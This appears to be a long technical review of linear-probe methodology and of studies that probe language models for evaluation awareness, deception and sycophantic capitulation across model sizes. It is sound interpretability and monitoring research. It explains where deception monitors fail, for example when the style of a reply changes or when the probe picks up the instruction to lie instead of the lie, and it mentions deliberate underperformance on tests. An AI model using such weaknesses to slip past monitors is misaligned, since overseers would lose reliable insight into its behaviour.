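Regularization adds a penalty for large weights to the probe's training objective, usually a constant times the sum of the squared weights. Using a direction with little variance requires a large weight, so a regularized probe mostly ignores such directions. This makes random training labels harder to fit and reduces the noise in held-out scores. But the same constant can have different effects in different models. If one model's activations are ten times longer than another's, its probe can produce the same outputs with weights a tenth the size, and the penalty falls to a hundredth.

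Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, remove this dependence by rescaling every coordinate to the same variance. They then choose each probe's penalty by testing several values on questions they do not use for the final score.

Researchers can also reduce every model's activations to the same number of dimensions before training the probe. With 2,000 examples and 128 dimensions, a least-squares probe would fit about 60 percent of random training labels, whatever the model's original width. The usual method, principal component analysis (PCA), keeps the directions with the most variance, but these may not be the ones that carry the property. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), reducing 10,752 features to 128 kept only 52.7 percent of the variance at one layer.

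The number of PCA dimensions can also determine which model scores highest. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs on a deception dataset for four models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The 12-billion-parameter model had the highest score with one dimension, the 4-billion-parameter model with three, and the 27-billion-parameter model with five. With 50 dimensions, all four scored above 0.99.

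Random projection replaces the activation with a few random combinations of its coordinates, so it does not favor high-variance directions in this way. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reduces activations to 64 such combinations. Because the projected activations still carry information about the property, the paper treats the result as a test of how much information survives compression, not as a chance baseline.

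### Five baselines

For a shuffled-label baseline, the researcher randomly reorders the training labels, retrains the probe and scores it on the true test labels, as in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*. Shuffling removes every real connection between activations and labels. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) uses both this kind of control and one that replaces the activations with random vectors. The models it tests include four sizes of Qwen2.5.

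On held-out data, the expected AUROC with shuffled labels is 0.5 for every model, so subtracting it does not correct for width. The shuffled-label baseline is more useful for finding errors in the procedure and measuring how much scores vary by chance.

**Control tasks.** A probe may succeed by memorizing which inputs go with which label. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb. In their control task, each word in the vocabulary gets one random tag and keeps it wherever it appears. Words in the test data often also occur in the training data, so a probe can do much better than chance by memorizing each word's tag.

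Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. On the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe and a small neural network had almost the same accuracy but very different selectivity:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
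| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The neural network's selectivity improved consistently with a smaller hidden layer but not with dropout, a common form of regularization that randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

A control task has to test for the shortcut the researcher suspects. Mehrafarin and Konstas probed activations from the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. They copied each activation into a run where the model answers the same question directly, and labeled the activation positive if that answer was correct. Activations from early in the reasoning are labeled positive more often, so a probe could score well using only an activation's position.

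One control gives every position a random label. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. Averaged over 25 tasks, the real probe for Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.836, compared with 0.615 and 0.552 for the two controls. Position therefore explains only a small part of the score.

One baseline is an untrained network. The researcher resets the model's weights to random values, keeps its width and depth, and trains the same probe on its activations. This removes everything the model learned in training but keeps much of the information about which words are in the input. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) did this with GPT-2 in *Probing via Prompting*. A linear probe for parts of speech was 90 percent accurate on the trained model and 39 percent accurate on the untrained one. Always guessing the most common tag would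 be 13 percent accurate, so the untrained network is a much stricter baseline than guessing.

One baseline is a classifier that sees only the text. If it can predict the label from word counts, a probe may be doing the same. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) requires one of its probes for moral content to beat a word-count classifier by at least 10 percentage points. Subtracting this baseline from a probe's accuracy shows how much of the score requires a language model. If every model reads the same texts, the baseline is the same at every model size, so subtracting it cannot change how the models rank.

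Superficial features can include a test's format as well as its words. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) examines probes that seem to distinguish three kinds of reasoning. Its checks include a probe that predicts which dataset a question came from and a classifier whose only input is the number of answer options. It also subtracts the part of the activations that a linear formula can predict from the format, then retrains the probe on the remainder.

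Wu and Wei found that many public safety datasets are too easy because the words alone reveal the label. They built new ones from minimal pairs, two examples that differ only in the words that decide the label. In one pair, the true statement is that a man served in the United States Army, and the false one is that he served in the Marine Corps. For their sycophancy dataset, they turned each statement into a conversation in which the user makes the claim and the assistant agrees. They counted agreement with a false claim as sycophancy. The pairs control for wording, but a probe that detects only whether the claim is false would still get a perfect score on this dataset.

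A positive control tests probing on a property that the activations should certainly contain, such as the language of the text, whereas the other baselines show what a probe can achieve when the property is absent. If a probe for deception fails and a probe trained the same way on the control also fails, the cause may be a coding error or too few examples. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* uses the same training procedure for sentiment and syntax as for moral content, and either could serve as a positive control. The control should use the same number of examples as the deception probe and be fairly difficult, because a probe can learn a very easy property from too few examples to learn deception.

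### Objections to selectivity

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) reject the distinction that control tasks rely on, between a probe that learned the task and a representation that contains the answer. They define probing as estimating mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the label. Any probe gives a lower bound on this quantity, and a more accurate probe generally gives a tighter one, so they argue that researchers should always use the best probe they can find, however complex.

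Their argument also affects comparisons between model sizes. If every input produces a different activation, the activation identifies the input and so contains all the information the input has about the label. This would be true of models of any size, even untrained ones, so any trend in probe accuracy across sizes would have to come from something other than the amount of information.

Models differ in how easily a probe can extract the information. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this and call for a formal definition of ease of extraction. Ease is the relevant quantity for a safety monitor, because a monitor has to use little compute and developers have few labeled examples of deception. The case for always using the best probe is also weaker here, because which probe is best depends on the amount of data. For Qwen2.5-32B, Wu and Wei found that a simple probe on one layer was better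 with fewer than about 9,100 labels, and one that reads every layer was better with more.

Pimentel and colleagues also propose a baseline called the control function, which discards part of the information in an activation, for example everything except the identity of the current word. The gain is the information in the full activation minus the information that remains after this step. In their experiments on grammatical relations between words, BERT, another early language model, had at most 12 percent more information than this baseline.

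Li and colleagues found a different problem with control tasks, which are supposed to measure the probe alone because no representation could contain random tags. They tested this assumption by running the control task on trained and untrained versions of GPT-2. They used two ordinary probes and a method they call prompting, which trains a short series of vectors to place before the text so that the model itself outputs the tag.

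| Method | Control task, trained GPT-2 | Control task, untrained GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 48.8% | 35.8% |
| Neural network probe | 69.6% | 45.7% |
| Prompting | 74.5% | 7.7% |

With the same method, accuracy on random tags varied greatly between representations. Judged by selectivity on the trained model, prompting would be the worst of the three methods. Yet it was the least able to learn the real task from the untrained network, where it barely beat guessing the most common tag.

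Selectivity can therefore change with model size for reasons unrelated to the property. If individual words are easier to recognize in a larger model's activations, control accuracy will rise and selectivity will fall, even if deception is just as easy to read. Hewitt and Liang's comparison of two ELMo layers may show a similar effect. Accuracy was slightly higher on the first layer (97.2 percent versus 96.6 percent), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). They suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

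One reply to these objections is to measure ease directly. Barez and colleagues describe a 2020 proposal by Voita and Titov to score probes by description length, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. In one version, the probe predicts each batch of labels before training on it, and every wrong or uncertain prediction adds bits. Cover's result does not affect this score, because a probe that can fit any 2,000 random labels still cannot predict the next one. Probes that learn from few examples also score better.

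Barez and colleagues still recommend reporting control tasks. This is reasonable if control accuracy appears as a separate number for each model, so that readers can see whether a change in selectivity came from probe accuracy on the property or on the control task.

### Choosing the best layer

Researchers often train a probe at every layer and report the highest score. As in a search for the best steering layer, that score is partly luck, and a deeper model has more layers that could score high by chance.

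Suppose a property is absent and the test set has 50 positive and 50 negative examples. The AUROC at any one layer then has an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.058. If the layers were independent, the results would be:

| | 24 layers (Qwen2.5-0.5B) | 48 layers (Qwen2.5-14B) |
|---|---|---|
| Average AUROC of the best layer | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Chance that some layer exceeds 0.6 | 65% | 88% |

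The deeper model's advantage is small, but both scores are well above 0.5. Neighboring layers have similar activations, so picking the best layer inflates the score by less than the table shows. With a test set of 36,000 examples, like Wu and Wei's, chance alone would put the best of 48 layers less than 0.01 above 0.5.

When a researcher reports the best probe accuracy across layers, the baseline has to be chosen the same way. The researcher shuffles the labels, trains a probe on the shuffled labels at every layer, and records the best score. Repeating this with many different shuffles gives the range of best scores to expect by chance. Each shuffle should be the same for all layers to preserve the similarity between neighboring layers. If the researcher also searched over token positions or types of probe, the baseline has to include that search.

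Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing the layer on separate examples or fixing it in advance. Mehrafarin and Konstas considered only three late layers in each model and reported the middle one, whose average AUROC was within 0.003 of the best. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting the trend across layers as well as the peak.

### Scores below 0.5

A probe with an AUROC of 0.2 ranks most pairs the wrong way round. As a monitor for deception, it would raise more alarms about honest replies than about deceptive ones. Some researchers report how far an AUROC is from 0.5, which gives this probe the same score as one with an AUROC of 0.8.

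A probe's AUROC can fall below 0.5 when it is applied to new data. Suppose a capitulation probe was trained on conversations in which the flips had hesitant wording, but in a new set the holds sound hesitant instead. If its AUROC is 0.8 on the first set and 0.2 on the second, the average is 0.5, which correctly suggests that the probe does not generalize. The average distance from 0.5 is 0.3, which wrongly suggests that the probe is useful.

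The distance is also biased upward, because it can never be negative. With 50 positive and 50 negative examples and no real signal, it averages about 0.05. A researcher may reverse a probe that points the wrong way, but has to use separate examples to decide whether to reverse it before scoring the probe.

### Combining the score and the baseline

Three common ways to combine a probe's score with its baseline are the difference, the ratio and the share of remaining headroom:

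share of headroom = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

They can disagree when scores are close to 1, as in this invented example:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Probe AUROC | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Baseline AUROC | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Difference | **0.30** | 0.08 |
| Ratio | **1.50** | 1.09 |
| Share of headroom | 75% | **80%** |

The large model's baseline already puts 90 percent of pairs in the right order, so its probe could not have beaten the baseline by more than 0.10. The difference and the ratio don't account for this limit, and both make the property look much clearer in the small model. The share of headroom does account for it. The large model's probe reduces the share of pairs in the wrong order from 10 percent to 2 percent, which removes 80 percent of the baseline's errors.

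The choice also affects the ELMo result. The second layer's selectivity was 5.4 points higher, but its control accuracy was lower, which left more room for improvement. Both layers close 90 percent of the gap between control accuracy and a perfect score, so they are equal by this measure.

The ratio is the least useful of the three because chance-level AUROC is 0.5 rather than 0. Subtracting 0.5 from every score before taking the ratios would change them from 1.50 and 1.09 to 4.0 and 1.2.

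The share of headroom has weaknesses too. An error of 0.01 in AUROC could move the large model's share down to 70 percent or up to 90 percent, but would move the small model's share by only 2.5 points. The formula also assumes that a perfect score is possible. If some labels are wrong, the highest achievable AUROC might be 0.98, which the large model has already reached.

A combined number can also hide a weak result. In one task, Mehrafarin and Konstas's probe for Qwen2.5-7B had an AUROC of only 0.524, but its selectivity against shuffling within positions was 0.042 because the control scored 0.482. Nearly half of the apparent advantage came from the control scoring slightly below chance. Reporting the score and the baseline separately makes such cases visible.

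### The duplication test

Writing every coordinate twice turns 896 coordinates into 1,792, but it doesn't change which labelings a probe can separate, because the activations still span at most 896 dimensions. Putting 1,792 into Cover's formula would wrongly suggest that a probe can now separate almost any random labeling of 2,000 activations.

The score of a difference-of-averages probe also keeps its meaning. Its value for each activation becomes

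(h, h) · (v̂, v̂)/√2 = √2 (h · v̂)

All values grow by the same factor, so their order and the AUROC stay the same. PCA followed by a probe also gives the same result, apart from a change of scale, because each principal component still explains the same share of the variance.

Duplicating each coordinate of a representation can change a regularized probe. The probe can replace each weight w with two weights of w/2, whose squares add up to w²/2. This halves the squared-weight penalty for the same predictions, so a fixed penalty coefficient has half its former effect. Choosing the coefficient separately for each model largely corrects this. Rescaling each coordinate does not correct it, and also makes the probe's score depend on the choice of axes, which a rotation can change without changing the network's function.

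Dividing all activations by their root-mean-square length solves both problems. Duplication multiplies that length by √2, so after the division each copy is 1/√2 of its former size. The probe then needs two weights of w/√2, whose squares add up to w², so the penalty is unchanged. The division also cancels a tenfold change in the length of the residual stream.

Baselines based on shuffled labels, control tasks or the text alone pass the duplication test if the probe does, but a baseline from an untrained network does not. Duplicating the coordinates of a trained model of width 896 gives a model of width 1,792 that computes the same function. In a newly initialized network of width 1,792, the coordinates are all different random functions of the input, which may give the probe more distinct features and raise the baseline. Matching the untrained network's width to the trained model's is therefore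 fair only if the trained model makes real use of that width.

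## What probes have shown about safety properties as models grow

Researchers have used probes to track two safety properties, evaluation awareness and deception, across models of different sizes. They reported a clear trend with size for each property, but both trends changed when they or others used different models, prompts or layers.

### A probe for evaluation awareness

Most of this work copies a method that Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) used on Llama-3.3-70B in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. They wrote short questions to the model about whether it is being tested, and paired each with two opposite answers. The probe's direction is the difference between the average activations at the two kinds of answer.

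They tested the direction on prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, which labels each prompt as coming from an evaluation or from deployment (ordinary use). A prompt's score is the average of h · v̂ over all its tokens. The AUROC was 0.816 at the best layer (layer 23 of 80), compared with 0.517 for a random direction. Two text-only classifiers scored 0.584 using the prompt's length and 0.598 using the number of special characters.

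The direction comes from answer tokens, but the score is an average over prompt tokens, and the direction may not mean the same thing in both. Whether a high score goes with deployment or evaluation varies by layer, so the AUROC can fall well below 0.5.

### The claim of a power law

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied this method to what they describe as 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They built each model's directions from 203 contrastive prompts and tested them on 400 prompts from the dataset. For each model, they took the best layer and plotted how far its AUROC was from 0.5 against the model's parameter count. They concluded that evaluation awareness follows a power law, which would let developers forecast it in larger models.

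The paper presents a scatter plot with a smoothed trend line as its evidence, but gives no exponent, measure of fit or confidence interval. A power law with a positive exponent also can't hold indefinitely, because an AUROC can't be more than 0.5 away from 0.5. If that distance rose from 0.20 at 1 billion parameters to 0.30 at 10 billion, the same law would give 0.45 at 100 billion and an impossible 0.675 at 1 trillion.

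The sample is also smaller than the count of 15 models suggests. The paper names only ten models outside the Qwen family: five Gemma 3, two Llama 3.1, two Phi-3 and one GPT-OSS. The count may therefore include Qwen2.5 models, which Chaudhary and colleagues left out of the main analysis. They considered Qwen's results anomalous and cited reports that Qwen models had seen benchmark data in training. An appendix shows that Qwen's scores did not rise with size, so leaving the family out made the trend look more general than it was.

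### Eleven models without a common trend

In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) used the same kind of probe and the same 400 test prompts on 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen2.5. He also asked each model directly whether each prompt came from an evaluation or from deployment.

| Model | Parameters | Best AUROC | Relative depth of best layer | Accuracy of the model's own answers |
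|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.711 | 0.33 | 56.0% |
| | 1.5 billion | 0.791 | 0.96 | 49.2% |
| | 3 billion | 0.792 | 0.97 | 47.5% |
| | 7 billion | 0.690 | 0.56 | 59.0% |
| | 14 billion | 0.754 | 0.021 | 61.5% |
| | 32 billion | 0.730 | 0.031 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 0.756 | 0.885 | 77.0% |
| | 9 billion | 0.660 | 0.976 | 61.0% |
| | 27 billion | 0.586 | 0.304 | 50.7% |
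| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 0.873 | 0.375 | 50.8% |
| | 3 billion | 0.694 | 0.43 | 51.5% |

With 200 prompts of each kind, sampling error alone can move an AUROC by about ±0.05. That could readily explain the difference between the 14 and 32 billion parameter Qwen2.5 models, but not the drop between 3 and 7 billion or the drop in Gemma 2. A straight line through the six Qwen scores is almost flat, but six points are too few to rule out a rise or fall of more than 0.02 per doubling of size. Manek's results are therefore good evidence against one smooth law for all model families, and weaker evidence that size has no effect within Qwen2.5.

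Gemma 2's largest model may carry no usable signal. Its score of 0.586 is slightly lower than the 0.598 that Nguyen and colleagues got by counting special characters. It is also close to the roughly 0.56 that the best of its 46 layers would reach by chance if the layers were independent and uninformative.

### What could explain the disagreement

The two studies' data conflict less than their conclusions. The main analyses share no models, and neither study found a steady rise in Qwen2.5, the only model family both tested.

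The choice of model family matters. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, ran the same kind of probe on about three dozen models. Their scores for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 models, 0.860 and 0.696, are close to Manek's. In the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models, the AUROC rose from 0.680 at 1 billion parameters to 0.755 at 4 billion and 0.810 at 12 billion, in line with the claim of Chaudhary and colleagues, who studied only instruction-tuned models. But in the base versions, which had no instruction tuning, it rose from 0.761 to 0.773 and then fell to 0.696.

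Manek emphasizes that the earlier study covered few sizes in each family. With only two sizes, the trend depends on which two the researcher picks. In Qwen2.5, comparing the models with 0.5 and 14 billion parameters would show a rise from 0.711 to 0.754, but comparing those with 3 and 7 billion would show a fall from 0.792 to 0.690.

The studies also summarize the layers differently. Chaudhary and colleagues use the AUROC's distance from 0.5, which also credits layers where the direction is reversed, while Manek uses the highest AUROC, which ignores those layers. This choice could matter a good deal. In the instruction-tuned 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, Nayan and colleagues found a best AUROC of 0.755 but an average over layers of 0.465, so some layers must have been below 0.5. Neither Chaudhary and colleagues nor Manek reports both summaries for the same models, so the effect on the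 trend is unknown.

Layer selection is a less likely explanation, because both studies chose the best layer on the same prompts they used for the final score. This inflates both results, though only slightly with 400 prompts.

Manek tested the contamination explanation most directly. He gave each model the first 60 percent of each of 50 test questions and measured how closely its continuation matched the rest. The overlap was low for every model, from 0.11 to 0.16 out of 1, and Qwen did not stand out. He also compared each model's perplexity on the test prompts and on similar prompts from the same benchmark. Perplexity was higher on the test prompts for all 11 models, the opposite of what memorization would produce. The comparison prompts partly overlap with the test prompts, and the models' training data could have included general material about AI evaluations, but there is no sign that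 Qwen had memorized these questions.

Chaudhary and colleagues also checked the effect of the template that marks which part of a conversation is the user's. For GPT-OSS-20B, the developer's template gave a much higher score than two alternatives. They tested this on only one model, so nobody knows how much of the variation between families comes from templates.

### Evaluation prompts look different

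Benchmark questions often have a fixed layout, such as four lettered options, which ordinary requests rarely have. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) tested whether a probe on Llama-3.1-8B responded to a prompt's layout or its purpose. She trained the probe to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary chat requests, then had another model rewrite chat requests as benchmark questions. The probe classified 94.5 percent of the rewritten requests as evaluation, but almost none of those rewritten in an academic tone with their layout unchanged.

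She then trained a probe on prompts for both purposes in both layouts, and the error on rewritten requests fell to 7.2 percent. This probe may have detected purpose, but the informal evaluation prompts all came from one collection of dialogues, so it could also have learned to recognize that collection.

Devbunova's probes learned from benchmark and chat prompts, not from questions about being tested, so her result does not automatically apply to the scaling studies. Nayan and colleagues tested the yes-or-no type of probe on her prompts, using Gemma models. For the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models, the trend with size disappeared:

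| Parameters | AUROC, Situational Awareness Dataset | AUROC, prompts with layout controlled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.680 | 0.745 |
| 4 billion | 0.755 | 0.673 |
| 12 billion | 0.810 | 0.728 |

The probes still score above chance on the controlled prompts, so layout does not fully explain their scores. However, the steady rise appears on only one set of test prompts, and a measure of the model's evaluation awareness should keep its trend when only the test prompts change.

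### The best layer moves

Manek's main finding is that the best layer moves from late in the network to early as models grow. In Qwen2.5, it is 96 or 97 percent of the way through the models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, but only 2 or 3 percent of the way through the two largest. The smallest Qwen2.5 model is an exception, with its best layer a third of the way through. In Gemma 2, the best layer is 88.5 and 97.6 percent of the way through the two smaller models and 30.4 percent of the way through the largest.

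Manek cautiously suggests that small models detect evaluations from local cues that take many layers to become linearly readable, while large models represent the distinction more abstractly and from an earlier point. The position of the early peaks makes this doubtful. Qwen2.5-14B has 48 layers, so a relative depth of 0.021 is layer 1. Manek counts layers from 1 and records the input to each layer. If this numbering is right, the probe works best in this model on the token embedding, before attention has moved any information between tokens. The average embedding over a prompt depends only on which tokens the prompt contains and how often, so the probe would be a kind of word-count classifier. Even if the count started at 0, the activation would have passed through only one layer.

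A shift in depth undermines any comparison at equal relative depth. In this invented example, a small and a large model have their best layers at opposite ends:

| Relative depth | AUROC, small model | AUROC, large model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.58 |

A researcher who probed both models at a relative depth of 0.02 would find that evaluation awareness rises with model size. The same researcher would find that it falls with size at 0.97 and stays the same at 0.50. Using the best layer of each model avoids having to choose one depth, but if one probe is near the input and the other is near the output, they may be measuring different things. A score based on vocabulary in one model is hard to compare with a score based on the meaning of the whole prompt in another.

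The best layer is also an unstable statistic. If two distant layers have almost the same AUROC, a small disturbance can move the maximum from one to the other. The Qwen3 models can run with or without a "thinking" mode, a setting that changes the prompt template but not the weights. Nayan and colleagues probed them both ways:

| Qwen3 parameters | Relative depth, thinking off | Relative depth, thinking on | AUROC, thinking off | AUROC, thinking on |
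|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.718 | 0.734 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.750 | 0.700 |
| 4 billion | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.748 | 0.729 |
| 8 billion | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.727 | 0.778 |
| 14 billion | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.684 | 0.696 |

With thinking on, the best layer is early in all but the smallest model, roughly as Manek's account predicts. With thinking off, the best layer is latest in the largest model. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the best layer moved across most of the network while its AUROC changed by only 0.012.

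The two studies also disagree about Gemma 2-9B. Manek finds its best layer next to the output, while Nayan and colleagues find it at layer 4 in both the base and instruction-tuned versions. The shift from late to early layers has therefore been observed in a few models, but it is not an established effect of size.

### Probe scores and the models' own answers

A probe score matters more for safety if it predicts what the model does. In Manek's data, the relationship between probe scores and accuracy on the direct question depends on the model family. Across the six Qwen2.5 sizes, the rank correlation is −0.6. The two models with the highest probe scores answered no better than guessing, and the one with the lowest score was among the most accurate. In Gemma 2, probe scores and accuracy fall together.

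Manek concludes that probes usually reveal more than the models' answers do, but he compares AUROCs with accuracies, which are on different scales. If the scores for each kind of prompt follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.792 corresponds to an accuracy of about 72 percent with the best threshold, still far above the 47.5 percent that Qwen2.5-3B achieved. But Gemma 2-2B's AUROC of 0.756 corresponds to about 69 percent, below the 77 percent accuracy of the model's own answers. The comparison is unreliable for Llama 3.2-1B, which had the highest AUROC, because only 60 percent of its answers were in a usable form.

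Nayan and colleagues asked a similar question about whole conversations. The AUROC of the models' own judgments rose by about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in parameters, and instruction tuning added between 0.05 and 0.17 within a model family. These judgments had almost no correlation with the probe scores (−0.11), so the probe would have been of very little use for deciding which models are best at recognizing tests.

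Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, counted how often six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters mentioned a test without being asked, using a language model as the judge. At least 93.9 percent of each model's replies were rated as showing no sign of awareness. The share with some sign was about 5 percent in both Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, but it rose from 3.2 to 6.1 percent between the two sizes of Olmo 3. The correlation between the judge's ratings and the probe score never exceeded 0.19 at any layer, and in four of the six models a random direction did at least as well. But almost every reply got the same rating, so even a good probe would have had little variation to predict.

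Adding the probe's direction to the activations made the four steered models talk more about being tested. The direction can therefore influence such remarks even though natural variation along it does not predict them, which is another reason to report probe scores and steering effects separately.

### Deception probes and changes of style

A different problem with deception probes is that their scores on ordinary test data are too close to perfect to show a trend with model size. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* covers Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once with a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) asking for honesty and once with one asking for a false answer. A probe on the last token of the reply distinguished the two conditions with an AUROC of at least 0.998 at every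 size.

The paper then added a style to both instructions, asking the model to answer like a pirate, a small child or a robot, for example. Averaged over eight styles, the probes' AUROC was:

| Parameters | Average AUROC with a change of style |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.652 |
| 4 billion | 0.759 |
| 12 billion | 0.609 |
| 27 billion | 0.485 |

From 4 billion parameters upward, the probe becomes less robust as the model grows, until it does no better than chance. Taken at face value, this would mean that deception is hardest to monitor in the largest models.

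The paper attributes this result to the original probes having learned superficial differences between honest and false replies, such as hedging or length. Suppose that in the training data, a probe's scores for false and honest replies differ by 4, with 1 coming from the deception signal and 3 from style. If a large model follows the pirate instruction fully, all its replies have the same style and the gap shrinks to 1. If a small model follows it only halfway, half of the style difference remains and the gap is 2.5. The probe then looks less robust in the large model, although the deception signal is equally strong in both.

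Training on several styles breaks the link between style and label, so the probe has to use whatever else distinguishes the two conditions. The paper trained new probes on four of the styles for the 4- and 27-billion-parameter models and tested them on the other four. The AUROC was 0.979 in the smaller model and 0.983 in the larger one. The paper concludes that the decline with model size came entirely from the probes' narrow training data.

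Its own numbers suggest that the layer mattered at least as much. The later experiment used layer 34 of the largest model instead of layer 27, and it included a new probe trained on plain data for comparison. On the same four test styles, the averages were:

| Probe | 4 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Original experiment, plain training data | 0.778 | 0.485 |
| Later experiment, plain training data | 0.916 | 0.921 |
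| Later experiment, varied training data | 0.979 | 0.983 |

The gap between the two models had closed before any varied training. Varied training then raised each model's score by about 0.06. The paper attributes the change in the largest model to the new layer but does not explain why the smaller model's score rose from 0.778 to 0.916.

On plain data, every layer beyond the first 30 percent of the network had an AUROC above 0.996, so the choice of best layer was nearly arbitrary. Across resamples of the data, the best layer of the 4-billion-parameter model ranged from 3 to 94 percent of the depth. Two layers that perform equally well on plain data can evidently perform very differently when the style changes.

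In either case, the apparent effect of size came from how the researcher built the probe. Part of the curve remains unexplained because the paper did not train probes on varied styles for the models with 1 and 12 billion parameters. The style explanation also implies that the smallest model should have the most robust probe, because it follows style instructions least well, but its probe scored lower than the next larger model's.

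### The lie or the instruction to lie

A high score after varied training does not establish that the probe detects deception. In 29 to 41 percent of the cases labeled deceptive, the reply contained the correct answer despite the instruction to give a false one. The probes identified these failed lies about as well as the successful ones. The AUROC was 0.999 for failed lies and 0.998 for successful lies in the 4-billion-parameter model, and 0.998 and 1.000 in the largest model.

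The paper acknowledges that the probe may therefore detect the deceptive prompt rather than the deception. The check for successful lies only searches the reply for the exact wording of the correct answer, so one reply that said "World War II" counted as a lie because the answer key had "WWII". Such errors would make a difference between the two groups harder to see, but they are unlikely to hide a large one.

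The tests with new styles are inconclusive because their prompts still instruct the model to give a false answer before specifying the style. A probe that detects this instruction would pass on every style. A classifier given only the text scored between about 0.48 and 0.56, which also suggests that the probe uses more than the wording of the reply. The paper reports that the difference between the probe's score and the text classifier's grows with model size, from 0.442 to 0.522. This growth comes almost entirely from the text classifier falling below chance in the two largest models, since the probe scores near 1 in every model.

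Probes trained on these factual questions also transferred poorly to a dataset in which the model contradicts its own beliefs. The AUROCs, from the smallest model to the largest, were 0.217, 0.215, 0.753 and 0.147. Ranking the probes by distance from 0.5 would wrongly put the largest model's probe first, because it scored furthest below chance.

Detecting an instruction to lie could still be useful, for instance to flag a model operating under a malicious prompt. It is less relevant to a model that deceives without being instructed to. To address this, the paper proposes a dataset of deception that arises without instructions in the system prompt. Its attempt at a related dataset, in which models deliberately underperform on a test, yielded at most one usable example per model.

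## Whether the measures agree when applied to the same models

Most of the trends with size described so far come from a single measure. Applying a second measure to the same models can check them. If probe accuracy and the ablation share both track how strongly a model represents capitulation, they should rise and fall together across models of different sizes. If probe accuracy improves from one size to the next while the ablation share stays flat, at least one of them may be measuring something different at the two sizes.

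Noise can also separate two good measures. A standard formula in statistics gives the correlation to expect between them:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first × reliability of second)

Reliability is the share of a measure's variation across models that would recur if the experiment were repeated. Two measures of the same property, each with a reliability of 0.5, would have an observed correlation of only 0.5. *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the angle between two directions. It compares their cosine with a ceiling, the cosine between directions built from two halves of the same data, and with a floor from random directions.

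The two measures may also agree because they share a confound, such as a poorly estimated direction. Suppose flips and holds are 1.6 standard deviations apart along the true capitulation direction, which gives an AUROC of 0.87. With few examples, a researcher might find a direction whose cosine with the true one is only 0.5. Along that direction, the groups are 0.8 standard deviations apart and the AUROC is 0.71. Ablating it removes only 0.5² = 25 percent of the difference between the groups along the true direction. A large model that rarely capitulates provides few flips for estimating the direction, so both measures could fall with model size even if the property stayed the same.

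### Capitulation in eight models

The most complete comparison is Aamir and Bin Adil's follow-up study, which measured behavior and probe accuracy in eight models and ablated a direction in three. They pre-registered their hypotheses, pass marks and order of experiments.

They tested each model on the questions it answered correctly from a set of 568 trivia questions. Each of the four kinds of objection had five wordings, and a language model judged the replies. To compute the AUROC, they left out one question at a time, built the direction from the others and scored the replies to the left-out question. A direction passed if its AUROC was at least 0.70 and exceeded a threshold from 20 reruns with shuffled labels.

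In the table, matched questions are those that produced both a flip and a hold. The recovery rate is the share of initially wrong answers that the model corrected after an objection.

| Model | Matched questions | AUROC | Shuffled-label threshold | Flip rate | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 17 | 0.678 | 0.686 | 17.9% | 3.6% |
| 1.5 billion | 61 | 0.632 | 0.580 | 31.0% | 7.9% |
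| 3 billion | 66 | 0.617 | 0.572 | 23.7% | 13.3% |
| 7 billion | 75 | **0.778** | 0.574 | 18.3% | 19.4% |
| 14 billion | 61 | **0.720** | 0.618 | 15.1% | 22.9% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 84 | 0.569 | 0.559 | 34.6% | 9.7% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 84 | 0.655 | 0.603 | 44.2% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 84 | **0.710** | 0.602 | 31.9% | 33.3% |

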